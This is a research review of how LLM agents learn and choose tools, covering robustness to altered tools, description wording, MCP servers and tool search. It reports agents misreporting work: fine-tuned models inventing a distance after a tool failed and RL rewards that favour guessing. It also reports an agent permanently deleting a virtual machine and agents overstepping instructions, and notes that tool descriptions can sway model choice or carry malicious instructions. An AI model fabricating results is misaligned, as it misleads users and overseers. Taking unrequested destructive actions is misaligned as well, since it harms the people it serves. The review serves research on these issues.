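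Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning*, trained an agent without working tools. Their tools come from ToolLLM's collection but exist only as text. A free 8-billion-parameter model writes the tasks, plays the user, makes up the tools' results and grades the attempts. They think it matters little whether an invented weather report is true, as long as the agent learns to choose the weather tool, pass the right city and date, and read the result. Their method scored highest on five of six test sets among those they compared on Qwen3-8B's base version. One of the five was BFCL's multi-turn set, where the model's score rose from zero to only 7.88%.

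### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

WEFT and ToolSpace both apply fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and most of ToolSpace's gain came from fine-tuning. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report different results in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to plan trips with six search tools while keeping to a budget and other constraints. They fine-tuned each model on 1,198 successful transcripts and then applied reinforcement learning on about 1,000 new requests, using four reward schemes.

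The fine-tuned models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters satisfied every constraint in 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7% of test cases. With the best reward scheme for each size, reinforcement learning raised these rates to 34.9%, 49.9% and 62.8%. Part of the gap exists because the researchers deliberately kept the fine-tuning stage small.

They then tested the trained models on an unfamiliar task, answering factual questions with a Wikipedia search tool. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% after fine-tuning and between 36.7% and 42.9% after reinforcement learning, depending on the reward. The reward that gives partial credit for each constraint had worked best for travel at this size, but it did worst on the questions. The best travel reward also did worst on the questions at 1.5 billion parameters, though not at 3 billion. A large gain on the training tools is therefore a poor predictor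 of how well a model will use a different tool.

The results of reinforcement learning also depend on how the reward is assigned. When Mao and colleagues gave a single reward for a whole long task, training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's τ²-Bench score from 59.7% to 56.6%. With a separate reward for each step, the score rose to 62.3%.

### The OpenAgent study

None of these experiments shows whether a model reads a tool's definition or recognises a familiar name, since either leads to the right call when the name and definition agree. To distinguish the two, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a fixed set of tools and then altered the tools, a problem setting they call OpenAgent.

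Their sandbox contains twelve tools for looking up places in Beijing, such as `caller_id_lookup`, which takes a telephone number and returns the name of a place. Random strings replace the real place names, and made-up numbers replace the telephone numbers, so the model cannot answer from memory. Finding a place's coordinates from its telephone number takes two calls, one to get the name and one to get the coordinates. Other tasks take up to six calls. The researchers used 6,050 tasks for training and 880 for testing, drawn from separate databases.

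The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on comparable computing budgets, one by supervised fine-tuning for 800 steps and the other by reinforcement learning for 280. On unaltered tools, accuracy rose from 29.3% before training to 82.3% with fine-tuning and 91.4% with reinforcement learning. The table shows the results after the researchers changed the tools. For tests that altered one tool at a time, it gives the figures for `get_adult_cost_by_name`, which returns a discounted ticket price.

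| Change at test time | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| "1" inserted in the name | 66.9% | 90.9% |
| Name replaced by a synonym | 78.5% | 87.7% |
| Name replaced by a random one | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| Familiar name, but description forbids the old use | 40.8% | 64.3% |
| Discount factor changed from 0.5 to 0.1 | 68.9% | 92.3% |
| Tool returns an error that names a replacement | 48.9% | 88.5% |
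| Tool returns nothing, without a warning | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Dependencies between tools reversed | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| All tools moved to a medical setting | 59.2% | 87.8% |

Changing the name to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` keeps its meaning the same, but it lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and had almost no effect on the other model. Random names such as `Tool_r6t7` leave the description as the only clue. Both models lost accuracy with these names but still solved most tasks, so each could use definitions to some extent.

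The forbidden name is the most informative test for safety, because the tool's name suggests an action that its description rules out. For instance, the researchers kept `search_map_coordinates` but changed its description to say that it returns fixed coordinates for the Eiffel Tower and exists only for testing connections. A new tool with a different name did the original job. In one failed transcript, the model still called the old tool and presented the result as the location of the place it was looking up. Reinforcement learning made such mistakes less common, but even the model trained this way fell from 91.4% accuracy to between 64% and 74%, depending on the tool.

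In the changed-rule test, the description gave a new discount factor and the model had to work back to the original price. In one transcript, the fine-tuned model stated the new factor correctly but then wrote 18.8 / 0.1 = 94.0. The correct answer is 188, and 94 is the result of dividing by 0.2, a factor from the training data. The model had copied the new rule into its working without applying it.

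Both models lost about half their accuracy when the dependencies between tools were reversed. In training, they had to look up the coordinates to get from a name to a telephone number. In the test, the lookups ran in the other direction, so one tool gave the telephone number directly from the name and the models had to plan a different route. The descriptions stated the new order, but both models often followed the old one. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the models' ability to read single definitions much more than their ability to work out from several definitions how the tools fit together.

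Lv and colleagues also write that robustness declines as training continues, but their detailed figures only partly support this. On the forbidden-name test with the ticket price tool, the reinforcement-learning model kept 82% of its ordinary accuracy at step 40 and 70% at step 280. The fine-tuned model's share rose from 32% at step 200 to 50% at step 800.

### Answering when there is no answer

In the last group of tests, the right response was to stop. In one test, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could replace it. Before fine-tuning, the model refused to answer in 12.2% of these cases, and after 800 steps of fine-tuning it refused in 0.2%. When the distance tool returned a message that it was unavailable, the fine-tuned model replied that it had calculated the distance and gave a figure of 10343.2.

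The reinforcement-learning model also refused too rarely, but its transcripts look different. In one, it noted that the tool was unavailable, assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise", and gave that as its answer. This is a little safer because a person who reads the whole transcript can see that the number is made up, but that information is lost if a program extracts only the final answer.

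Lv and colleagues trace the fine-tuned model's behaviour to its transcripts, in which every call had succeeded, so that it never had to react to a tool's result. For reinforcement learning they blame the reward:

reward = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × format

Every training task had an answer, so a correctly formatted refusal gets a reward of only 0.2. A correctly formatted guess that is right with probability p gets 0.8p + 0.2 on average. Refusing therefore never has a higher expected reward than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

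### The remedy and its limits

The proposed remedy, called Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, changes only the fine-tuning data:

D = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α · G(D_clean)

D_clean is the original set of transcripts, G is a procedure that inserts disturbances, and α is the share of disturbed transcripts, which Lv and colleagues set to 0.3. G inserts an unexpected message from a tool, such as a notice that the tool has been replaced, followed by a suitable correction. It also cuts some transcripts short with a fatal error and a refusal, and rewords tool names and documentation.

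The researchers tested the remedy on the hardest task from each group. The first three columns give the change in accuracy relative to unaltered tools, in percent, and the last gives the share of cases in which the model refused.

| Fine-tuning data (800 steps) | Forbidden name | Replacement named in error | Reversed dependencies | Refusal after fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean transcripts | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
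| Unexpected messages only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded definitions only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

The −50.4 figure is a relative change for one tool, whose accuracy fell by 41.5 percentage points, from 82.3% to 40.8%. The other two starting values do not match the study's detailed results. For reversed dependencies, those results give a relative fall of about 52%, not 28%. For the error that names a replacement, they give falls of 21% to 41%, depending on the tool. These mismatches leave the size of the improvement unclear, though its direction is clear.

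Much of the improvement comes from practising what the tests measure. Lv and colleagues generated the training disturbances without using the particular variations in the test set, but notices of replaced tools and fatal errors with no alternative occur in both. Practice with one of these kinds of disturbance did little for the other. A model that had practised only on unexpected messages refused in only 1.7% of cases where a fatal error left no alternative. The results for reversed dependencies are more encouraging, because no training transcript contained one. Training on reworded definitions was enough to reduce the fall from 28.0% to 10.6%, which suggests that it taught the model to rely more on descriptions in general.

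A model that gives up after any error could easily reach a refusal rate of 99.6%. The study did not measure how often the remedied model refuses tasks it could have completed (over-refusal), and it does not report the model's accuracy on unaltered tools. However, the remedied model usually carried on after an error that named a replacement, so it did not treat every error as final. It is unknown how the model would respond to a brief outage, when it should retry.

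The tasks are synthetic, and the tools' definitions are much simpler than those of many tools on real servers. As a check, the researchers replaced their distance tool with a live route-planning service from the Chinese map company Amap and retrained both models. The same patterns appeared, so the made-up tool results are unlikely to have caused them, but the check covered only one of the twelve tools.

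It is also unknown whether larger models behave the same way. Lv and colleagues trained only one model, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and gave it the same twelve tools throughout. A model trained on tens of thousands of tools has had far less chance to learn to rely on one name. Mao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues trained larger models on many more tools, but did not rename the tools or reverse their dependencies.

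WEFT's results give some indirect evidence about whether training affects how often models call tools that don't fit. BFCL includes requests that none of the offered tools can serve, where the model should make no call. WEFT-8B handled 66.9% of these correctly, compared with 77.2% for Qwen3-8B, while WEFT-14B handled 84.8% correctly, compared with 79.4% for its counterpart. Training on tool use can therefore make a model either more or less likely to call an unsuitable tool.

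The large training sets already contain part of the remedy. WEFT's transcripts include errors from which the teacher recovered, and 6% of the links in ToolSpace's map record a failed call followed by a successful one with another tool. But both projects keep only transcripts that complete the task, and neither describes a task in which the agent should stop. Tang and colleagues go further and give a negative reward whenever the agent finishes without calling a tool.

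## Experiments on the wording of tool descriptions

Lv and colleagues altered tools to find out whether a model reads their definitions. Other researchers have left the tools' programs unchanged and edited only the descriptions. A description can help a model use a tool correctly, for example by stating which date format it accepts. It can also lead the model to choose that tool over an equivalent one, which benefits the tool's developer but not the user. Researchers cannot distinguish these two effects if they count only how often a model chooses a tool.

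### Two copies of the same tool

The simplest test offers a model two tools that differ only in their descriptions. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted test cases from BFCL that each contain one request and one suitable tool. They added a copy of the tool with the same arguments and an edited description, then ran each case twice, once with the copy before the original and once after. A tool's score is the share of cases in which the model called it at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones.

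The order in which the tools were listed had a large effect by itself. When two identical tools also had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the one listed first in 80.2% of cases and the one listed second in 13.6%. Always listing the edited copy first could therefore make an edit that did nothing appear to have a large effect, and listing it second every time could hide the effect of an edit that worked. If each description comes first in half the cases, the advantage cancels out, and two identical tools each score about 46.9%, the average of the two rates.

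Faghih and colleagues then added one sentence of assertive praise to one of the descriptions. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4.1 correctly used the praised tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. The praise must often have outweighed the order. Even if the model had correctly used the praised tool every time it came first, it must have done so in at least 56.6% of cases where it came second to average 78.3%. Without praise, the model correctly used the second tool in 13.6% of cases. There is no sign that the praise helped the model complete the tasks, since the two tools' scores add up to 88.8%, compared with 93.8% for identical descriptions.

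Several other edits also led models to call a tool more often, including claims that it was actively maintained and mentions of well-known companies such as OpenAI and Google. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool with the right edits more than ten times as often as its unedited competitor. The model has no way to check such claims, and a developer can write "actively maintained" about a tool that nobody has updated for years.

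The researchers also tested the most effective edits against each other on 17 models. Assertive sentences and combinations of several edits did best, while claims that a tool was maintained worked especially well on proprietary models. Faghih and colleagues report that larger models and those trained to reason before answering were still susceptible to the edits.

If two companies offer identical `create_event` tools, the one with the bolder description will probably receive most of the calls, along with the titles of users' meetings and the attendees' names. Its results will also enter the model's context more often. A little praise in the description is enough to attract these calls, though a dishonest developer could also add malicious instructions.

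### Real tools from competing providers

Competing tools usually differ in their names, arguments and descriptions all at once. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools from the RapidAPI marketplace, for tasks such as weather forecasting and translation. They gave each model 100 requests per group and repeated each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. They then compared the tools' shares of the calls with an even split:

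δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i, and K is the number of tools. With five tools, δ is 0 if each receives 20% of the calls, 0.4 if one receives 60% and the others 10% each, and 0.8 if one receives them all. The same formula, applied to places in the list instead of tools, measures position bias.

| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards particular positions |
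|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |

Every model was far from an even split on at least one measure. In most groups of tools, one bias was high and the other low. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no tool stands out. The design also contributes to this pattern. A model that always chooses the same tool must choose every position equally often, because the rotation moves that tool through the list.

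The host can cancel out position bias on average by shuffling the tool list before each request. Preferences for particular tools are harder to remove. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the large Qwen3 model tended to favour the same tools and pass over the same tools, so a provider whose tools are rarely called by one of these models may get few calls from the others too.

Blankenstein and colleagues measured seven features of their 50 tools to find out what makes a tool popular. The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. Promotional wording had little consistent influence, unlike in the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, which added a strong sentence of praise and kept everything else the same. The marketplace tools differed in many ways and contained only whatever promotion their developers had written, so a sample of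 50 could easily miss an effect that a controlled edit reveals. Together, the seven features explained less than 40% of the variation in the tools' shares.

Edits to the marketplace descriptions confirmed that their content affects which tools the models choose. When the researchers replaced the most popular tool's description with random text, an average of about 42% of Gemini's choices moved to a different tool. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved about 34%. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. However, the same edit could reverse the models' preferences in one group of tools and barely affect them in another, so a provider cannot rely on copying a popular competitor's text. Some preferences remained even after the researchers scrambled the names, descriptions and argument explanations.

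Training is one possible source of such preferences. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of references to one language-identification tool. The tool's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, although its definition was unchanged. A model update can also shift tools' shares of calls. During the study, DeepSeek replaced the model behind its general-purpose interface without notice, and the shares in some groups varied so much between runs that the researchers had to repeat those runs.

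They propose having a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, pick out the tools that can do a job, and then having software choose one of them at random. In tests, 99.6% of the tools the model picked were suitable, and it found 88.6% of all the suitable ones. With this filter, GPT-4.1 mini's calls were spread much more evenly. The filter still relies on the tools' own descriptions, so it would probably admit a tool that falsely claims to do the job. Random choice also gives a slow or unreliable tool as many calls as a good one. Faghih and colleagues would instead base the choice on records of how tools have performed. Those records would have to include whether calls succeeded, because a simple count of calls would favour the tools that models already prefer.

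### One improved description among five

Developers can also attract calls by documenting a tool properly, which, unlike praise, adds useful information. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Docs to Descriptions* with ten groups of five real MCP servers. The servers in each group did similar work, such as managing files, calendars or databases. In each group, they rewrote one server's description and left the other four alone. The new descriptions corrected errors, said when to use the server, documented its arguments, results and side effects, and cut irrelevant detail. GPT-4o mini then chose the server with the new description for 72% of 1,000 requests.

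Wang and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 20%, the share each of five servers would receive if the model chose at random. They did not measure how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite. Since real competitors seldom receive equal shares, the true increase could be much larger or smaller than 52 percentage points. They also don't mention rotating the servers' order, so position may have affected the result. Still, the rewritten server's share was between 65% and 81% in all ten groups, so the rewriting probably had some effect.

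Wang and colleagues measured only tool selection, and only in one small model. A server that documents its arguments well may also receive more accurate calls, but they did not check whether the model completed more tasks. None of these studies of wording included a model released in 2026, so the size of the effects in current models is uncertain. Blankenstein and colleagues found that larger models were noticeably less biased than smaller ones, but still showed some bias.

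In another experiment, Wang and colleagues introduced defects deliberately. For ten types of server, they wrote descriptions that were good or bad in one quality at a time and left the code unchanged. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that the model had to rely on the descriptions. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini selected each version.

| Quality of the description | Done well | Done badly |
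|---|---|---|
| Functionality: states what the tool does and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy: matches the code | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness: covers arguments, results and side effects | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness: omits irrelevant detail | 10.6% | 9.1% |

A clear statement of the tool's function mattered most for vague requests such as "Read file", where it made a difference of 14.2 percentage points, compared with 9.5 points for detailed requests. The effect of completeness grew from 3.6 to 8.3 points as requests became more detailed.

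The model never sees a tool's code, so it cannot check whether a description is accurate. It probably selected tools with accurate descriptions more often because those descriptions contained more specific or more plausible details. A false description with equally specific details might work just as well, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

### Defects in published descriptions

Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six components: the tool's purpose, guidelines for use, limitations, explanation of arguments, examples, and overall length and completeness. An average below 3 on any component counted as a defect. By this measure, 56% of descriptions did not make the tool's purpose clear, 89.3% gave too little guidance on when or how to use it,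 and 89.8% did not adequately state its limitations.

The standard is strict enough that PayPal's description of its `create_invoice` tool, "Creates PayPal Invoice Link", scored poorly, even though most models could guess what the tool is for. A single low score was enough to label a tool's purpose unclear, as with an Airbnb search tool that received 3, 2 and 3. The 97.1% figure is therefore evidence that few developers write full descriptions, not that nearly all tools confuse models. The 23 servers maintained by companies and other official organisations did not score significantly better than the 80 from the open-source community.

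These scores are based only on the text, so a well-written description can score well even if the tool doesn't do what it says. Wang and colleagues compared descriptions with source code in a much larger collection of 10,831 servers, gathered in March 2025. They used GPT-4o mini to look for mismatches and sort them into 18 types of defect. They found 3,449 cases in which the description gave an argument the wrong meaning and 3,093 in which it did not describe what the tool returns. The most common defect was a name shared with other tools, with 7,894 cases.

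Some rarer defects matter more for safety. The model flagged 931 cases of behaviour that the description did not declare, 773 of missing side effects and 572 of described behaviour that did not exist. For example, the emails that `create_event` sends would be a missing side effect if its description did not mention them. The counts are rough, because Wang and colleagues report some defects per server and others per tool, and they did not run the programs to confirm the model's findings.

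### Do fuller descriptions help agents finish tasks?

Hasan and colleagues also tested whether better descriptions improve an agent's work. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the descriptions of the tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six fields, including finance, navigation and web search. To avoid invented examples, the researchers first ran the tools and gave the model records of successful and failed calls. The rewritten descriptions scored close to 5 on the six components. This was unsurprising because the model had worked from the same criteria and was also one of the three judges. The benchmark is a better test because programs check whether the agent has completed each task.

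| Model | Tasks completed, original text | Tasks completed, fuller text | Average steps, original text | Average steps, fuller text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain is 5.85 percentage points. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3-Next, the only model the researchers ran with both sets of descriptions. It completed 49 of the 231 tasks with the fuller text and 36 with the original, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For the other three models, the original scores come from the earlier MCP-Universe study, so differences between the two studies' set-ups may have contributed to the change.

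This also makes the reported increase in steps uncertain. Hasan and colleagues give a median increase of 67.46%, but Qwen3-Next used 26% fewer steps. All three increases come from comparisons with the earlier study. Qwen3-Next also received shorter descriptions than the others, without examples or explanations of the arguments, because its context was too small for the full text. The extra steps could therefore come from the longer descriptions or from the different set-up. Some of the extra steps helped. In one navigation task, the agent took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8.

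Results became worse in 4 of 24 cases (16.67%), where a case is one model's result in one field. Three of those declines were of a single task each, which is well within the normal variation of such agents. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 completed 10 web-search tasks instead of 15, but the researchers had replaced the search server used in the earlier study, and the new one may have caused the drop. There is therefore little evidence that the fuller descriptions did harm. Results improved in 13 cases, and three of those gains were also of one task each.

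Finance was the only field in which all four models improved, by between 15 and 32.5 percentage points. Its tools include the Yahoo Finance share-price tool whose original description did not list its date arguments. The researchers also ran the tool and found that a request for Salesforce's share price with 2 December 2020 as both start and end date returned nothing, because the end date must be later than the start date. The rewritten guidelines include an instruction to set the end date one day later. Such instructions help the user even when the model has no other tool to choose from.

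Longer descriptions did not always work better. With GPT-4.1 in finance, descriptions that contained only the purpose and guidelines led to 67.5% of tasks completed, compared with 57.5% for the full version. That is a difference of only four tasks, and it was the best of several combinations, so it may be partly due to chance. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the section on limitations hurt performance, because GPT-4.1 mini had filled part of it with vague remarks about contradictions in the tool's documentation. In navigation, the full version did best, with 31% of tasks completed, compared with 20% for purpose and guidelines. Leaving out the examples made no significant difference in any of the five pairings of model and field tested.

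The experiment required no changes to any server. Hasan and colleagues stored the new descriptions in a database and modified the client to show them to the model in place of the originals. An agent's developer can do the same to correct a poor description or remove a competitor's praise of its own tool. Anyone reviewing the agent then has to check the text the client passes to the model, since the server's definition may never reach it.

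## Experiments that give agents more tools

Adding a useful tool to an agent can make the agent worse at tasks it could already do. The tool's definition takes up space in the context, the model may confuse the tool with a similar one, and the tool's results may be very long. Connecting one MCP server may add dozens of tools at once, so these problems can build up quickly.

### The cost in context

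Suppose an agent has 200 tools and the average definition is 250 tokens long. The definitions then fill 200 × 250 = 50,000 tokens before any work begins, which is a quarter of a 200,000-token context. The agent's software also sends them again with each request. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, write the total for a session as

T = K · Σ τᵢ

K is the number of turns and τᵢ is the length of definition i in tokens. The example comes to 1.5 million tokens over 30 turns. Vendors usually charge less for text they have cached from an earlier request, but cached definitions take up just as much of the context.

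Real tool definitions vary greatly in length. Fei, Zheng and Feng (2025), in *MCP-Zero*, counted about 4,600 tokens for 26 tools on GitHub's server. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) gives 26,000 tokens for 35 tools on GitHub's server, roughly four times as many per tool. In Anthropic's example of a set-up with five servers and 58 tools, the definitions use about 55,000 tokens, and Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own work.

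Adding tools can cause errors as well as take up space. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the current manual page, warns that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50.

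### Microsoft's survey of 1,470 servers

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) examines how often published servers cause such problems. The researchers took servers from two catalogues, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub, and removed duplicates and any that would not start. Their software listed each remaining server's tools, and GPT-4.1 planned test calls to them.

Most of the 1,470 servers offered four tools or fewer. The largest offered 256, and each of the next ten offered more than 100. An agent can therefore end up with too many tools from one very large server or many small ones.

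The researchers found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The most common name, `search`, appeared on 32 servers. If two connected servers use the same tool name, a call to that name is ambiguous. OpenAI's agent toolkit stops with an error, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name. Prefixes don't help the model much with names like `websearch`, `web_search` and `search_web`, which differ but are easy to confuse.

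The median tool returned 98 tokens, but 16 tools returned more than 128,000. One of them returned 557,766 on average, more than the 400,000 that fit in GPT-5's context. A single call to one of these 16 tools can end a task that was going well.

GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 (59%) of the 5,983 results that the servers had not flagged as errors as containing an error. Software that checks only the flag would count these calls as successes. The model can still read the text of the result, but it is often useless. For example, one academic search tool returned "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs." The share is probably lower in ordinary use, because many servers connect to services that require a login, which the researchers could only partly test.

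Microsoft uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable by themselves make an agent less effective when it has them all. Its example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system of several agents that work together and can already browse the web and use a command line. If a developer adds GitHub's MCP server, the system has three ways to do the same job and must choose between them at every step. The three also don't share their state. Switching branches in the browser leaves the command line on the old branch, and permission to use the MCP tool doesn't log the browser in. One agent could then edit the old branch after another has switched to the new one. Microsoft presents this as an illustration and reports no experiment on it.

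### Do MCP tools help at all?

In *Help or Hurdle?*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models access to 30 sets of MCP tools, mostly for looking up information. They compared the models' scores with and without the tools on 25 existing datasets. Scores were on average 9.5% lower with tools than without. The average fall was 1.4% on knowledge tasks, 10.2% on reasoning and 17.0% on writing code. Qwen-2.5's score on one set of programming problems dropped from 0.79 to 0.38. Some scores rose, such as GPT-4's on a set of mathematics problems, which went from 0.39 to 0.65.

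The tools also increased the amount of text the models had to process. Song and colleagues report increases of between 3.25 and 236.5 times, although the smallest increase calculated from their published totals is just over four times.

This is weak evidence against tools in general, and better evidence that needless tool calls do harm, because the datasets are standard tests for models without tools and seldom require one. A Python exercise already contains everything needed to solve it, so a page of search results mostly adds distraction. Song and colleagues also instructed the models to use the tools, and analysed only the attempts in which a model did so. If models use tools more often on harder questions, this selection would make the tools look worse than they are.

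A separate test used 160 requests that did need a tool, such as requests for today's weather. The prompts did not mention tools. In its first reply, GPT-4 called a suitable tool 10% of the time and Claude 4 did so 38% of the time. After a follow-up message from the user, the figures rose to 34% and 86%. Several of these models failed to use tools when they needed them, but Llama 4 called one every time.

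### How tool search works

Tool search reduces the cost of definitions by keeping most of them out of the context until the model asks for them. In Anthropic's version, it works as follows:

1. The developer sends all the definitions with each request but marks most of them as deferred. Anthropic's servers can search the deferred definitions, but the model doesn't see them.
2. The model starts with a search tool and a few others. Anthropic suggests loading the three to five most frequently used tools from the start.
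3. When the model needs something else, it writes a query, such as "calendar". The search covers the tools' names and descriptions and those of their arguments.
4. The servers return up to five matches by default and insert their full definitions into the conversation.
5. The model chooses one, such as `create_event`, and calls it in the usual way.

In the example of 200 tools, the model might begin with five definitions and load five more, which together take up 2,500 tokens. The search tool adds about 500, for a total of about 3,000 tokens instead of 50,000. The total grows as the model searches for more tools, because the definitions it finds stay in the conversation.

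When a model searches for tools, a tool's description also affects whether the search returns it. Anthropic advises developers to include words in the description that users are likely to use. A developer could also add such words to make a tool appear in searches where it doesn't belong. If nothing matches, the model receives an empty list and may wrongly conclude that no suitable tool exists.

Fei and colleagues tested a similar method on API-Bank, an older set of conversations that call for particular tools. Their model describes the kind of server and the operation it wants, and software compares these descriptions with the catalogue. For catalogues organised by server, the software ranks each tool by

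score = (s × t) × max(s, t)

where s measures how closely the server matches the request in meaning and t does the same for the tool. API-Bank has no servers, so this test used only the match with the tool. The table shows how often each model chose the right tool in conversations with a single request.

| Model | Small relevant set, all loaded | Full set, all loaded | Full set, loaded on request |
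|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 97.6% | 69.2% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 92.8% | 94.2% | 96.6% |

The full set contained only 48 tools, yet loading all of them lowered Claude 3.5's score by more than 28 percentage points. GPT-4.1 lost little and Gemini did slightly better, so the number of tools an agent can manage depends heavily on its model. Search can also make an agent less accurate when there are few tools. In longer conversations with the small set, Claude chose correctly every time when all the tools were loaded, but only 91.4% of the time with search.

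The results also depend on whether the user or the model writes the query. When the software searched with the user's words, it found the right tool in only 71.6% of the single-request conversations. A user who asks an agent to "debug the file" doesn't mention needing one tool to read the file and another to run it, but the model can work this out and search for each.

### Searching among 18,000 tools

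API-Bank tests only whether the model picks the right tool. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could finish office tasks in a simulated software company. Its MCP servers provide 18,505 tools, of which 16,837 are for Microsoft's cloud platform Azure and the rest are for the company's chat, files, code and project planning.

Six models each attempted 175 tasks in three set-ups. In the first, the agent used a text-based browser. In the second, it had no browser and had to search for MCP tools. In the third, it received a short list of tools the researchers had selected for the task. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

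| Model | Browser | Tool search | Tools selected by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0% | 27.4% | 36.0% |
| o3 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.6% | 22.9% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 44.6% |

Tool search beat the browser for every model except GPT-5 mini. It was also cheaper, with GPT-5's average cost per task falling from $2.20 to $0.85. GPT-5 came close to its result with the selected tools, while GPT-5 mini fell 16 percentage points short. The searching agent had no browser, so the experiment does not test Microsoft's concern about agents that have both tool search and a browser.

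The researchers also examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with the selected tools but failed with search. Fewer of these failures than they had expected happened because the agent couldn't find a tool. In a third of the failures, the agent found a tool that looked relevant and used it even though this meant departing from its instructions. For instance, when asked to send someone a direct message, it posted in a channel and tagged the person, so others could read the message. In about half, it found the right tools but ignored part of the task. For example, it deleted only some of the code repositories it was supposed to delete. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues suspect that the longer context and the extra work of searching made the model follow instructions less closely.

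Azure was much harder. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 each completed nine of ten simple tasks, such as deleting a named resource, but none completed more than one of seven complex tasks, such as repairing a broken application. The agents often assumed that a fault had its most common cause, left repairs half done or never checked whether the application worked. GPT-5 also permanently deleted a virtual machine by mistake. Through search, it could do nearly everything a cloud administrator can. The researchers recommend involving a person in such work.

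### Tool search in current products

Anthropic released its tool search in November 2025. In the company's internal tests with large sets of MCP tools, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic does not say how many tasks or tools these tests included. Opus 4.5 scored higher without search than Opus 4 did with it, which suggests that large tool sets become less of an obstacle as models improve.

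The feature now accepts up to 10,000 deferred tools and works with current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The manual gives no accuracy figures for these models, so it is unclear whether the warning about 30 to 50 tools applies to them as strongly as to older ones. Tool search is on by default in Anthropic's kit for building agents, although the company says loading all the tools is usually faster when there are fewer than about ten.

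Other developers have built similar features. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex defers MCP tools by default and ranks them by the words they share with the query. Another agent, Hermes, switches to search once the definitions from MCP servers and plugins would fill more than 10% of the context. Mistral's Vibe delays only the connection to a server. Once Vibe connects, the model sees every tool.

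*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) points out that benchmarks of tool use, such as BFCL, typically take the set of available tools as given, whereas a working agent's software must decide which tools to show the model at each step. A model's benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform with a large catalogue of tools.

Tool search doesn't shorten long tool results, so Anthropic also lets Claude write a program that calls the tools and passes on only what the model needs. In the company's example, an agent has to find out which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. Ordinary calls would put more than 2,000 expense items into the context, but the program adds them up and returns two or three names. On complex research tasks, this method cut average token use from 43,588 to 27,297. However, the model never sees most of the data, so it has less chance to notice an error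 or a suspicious entry.

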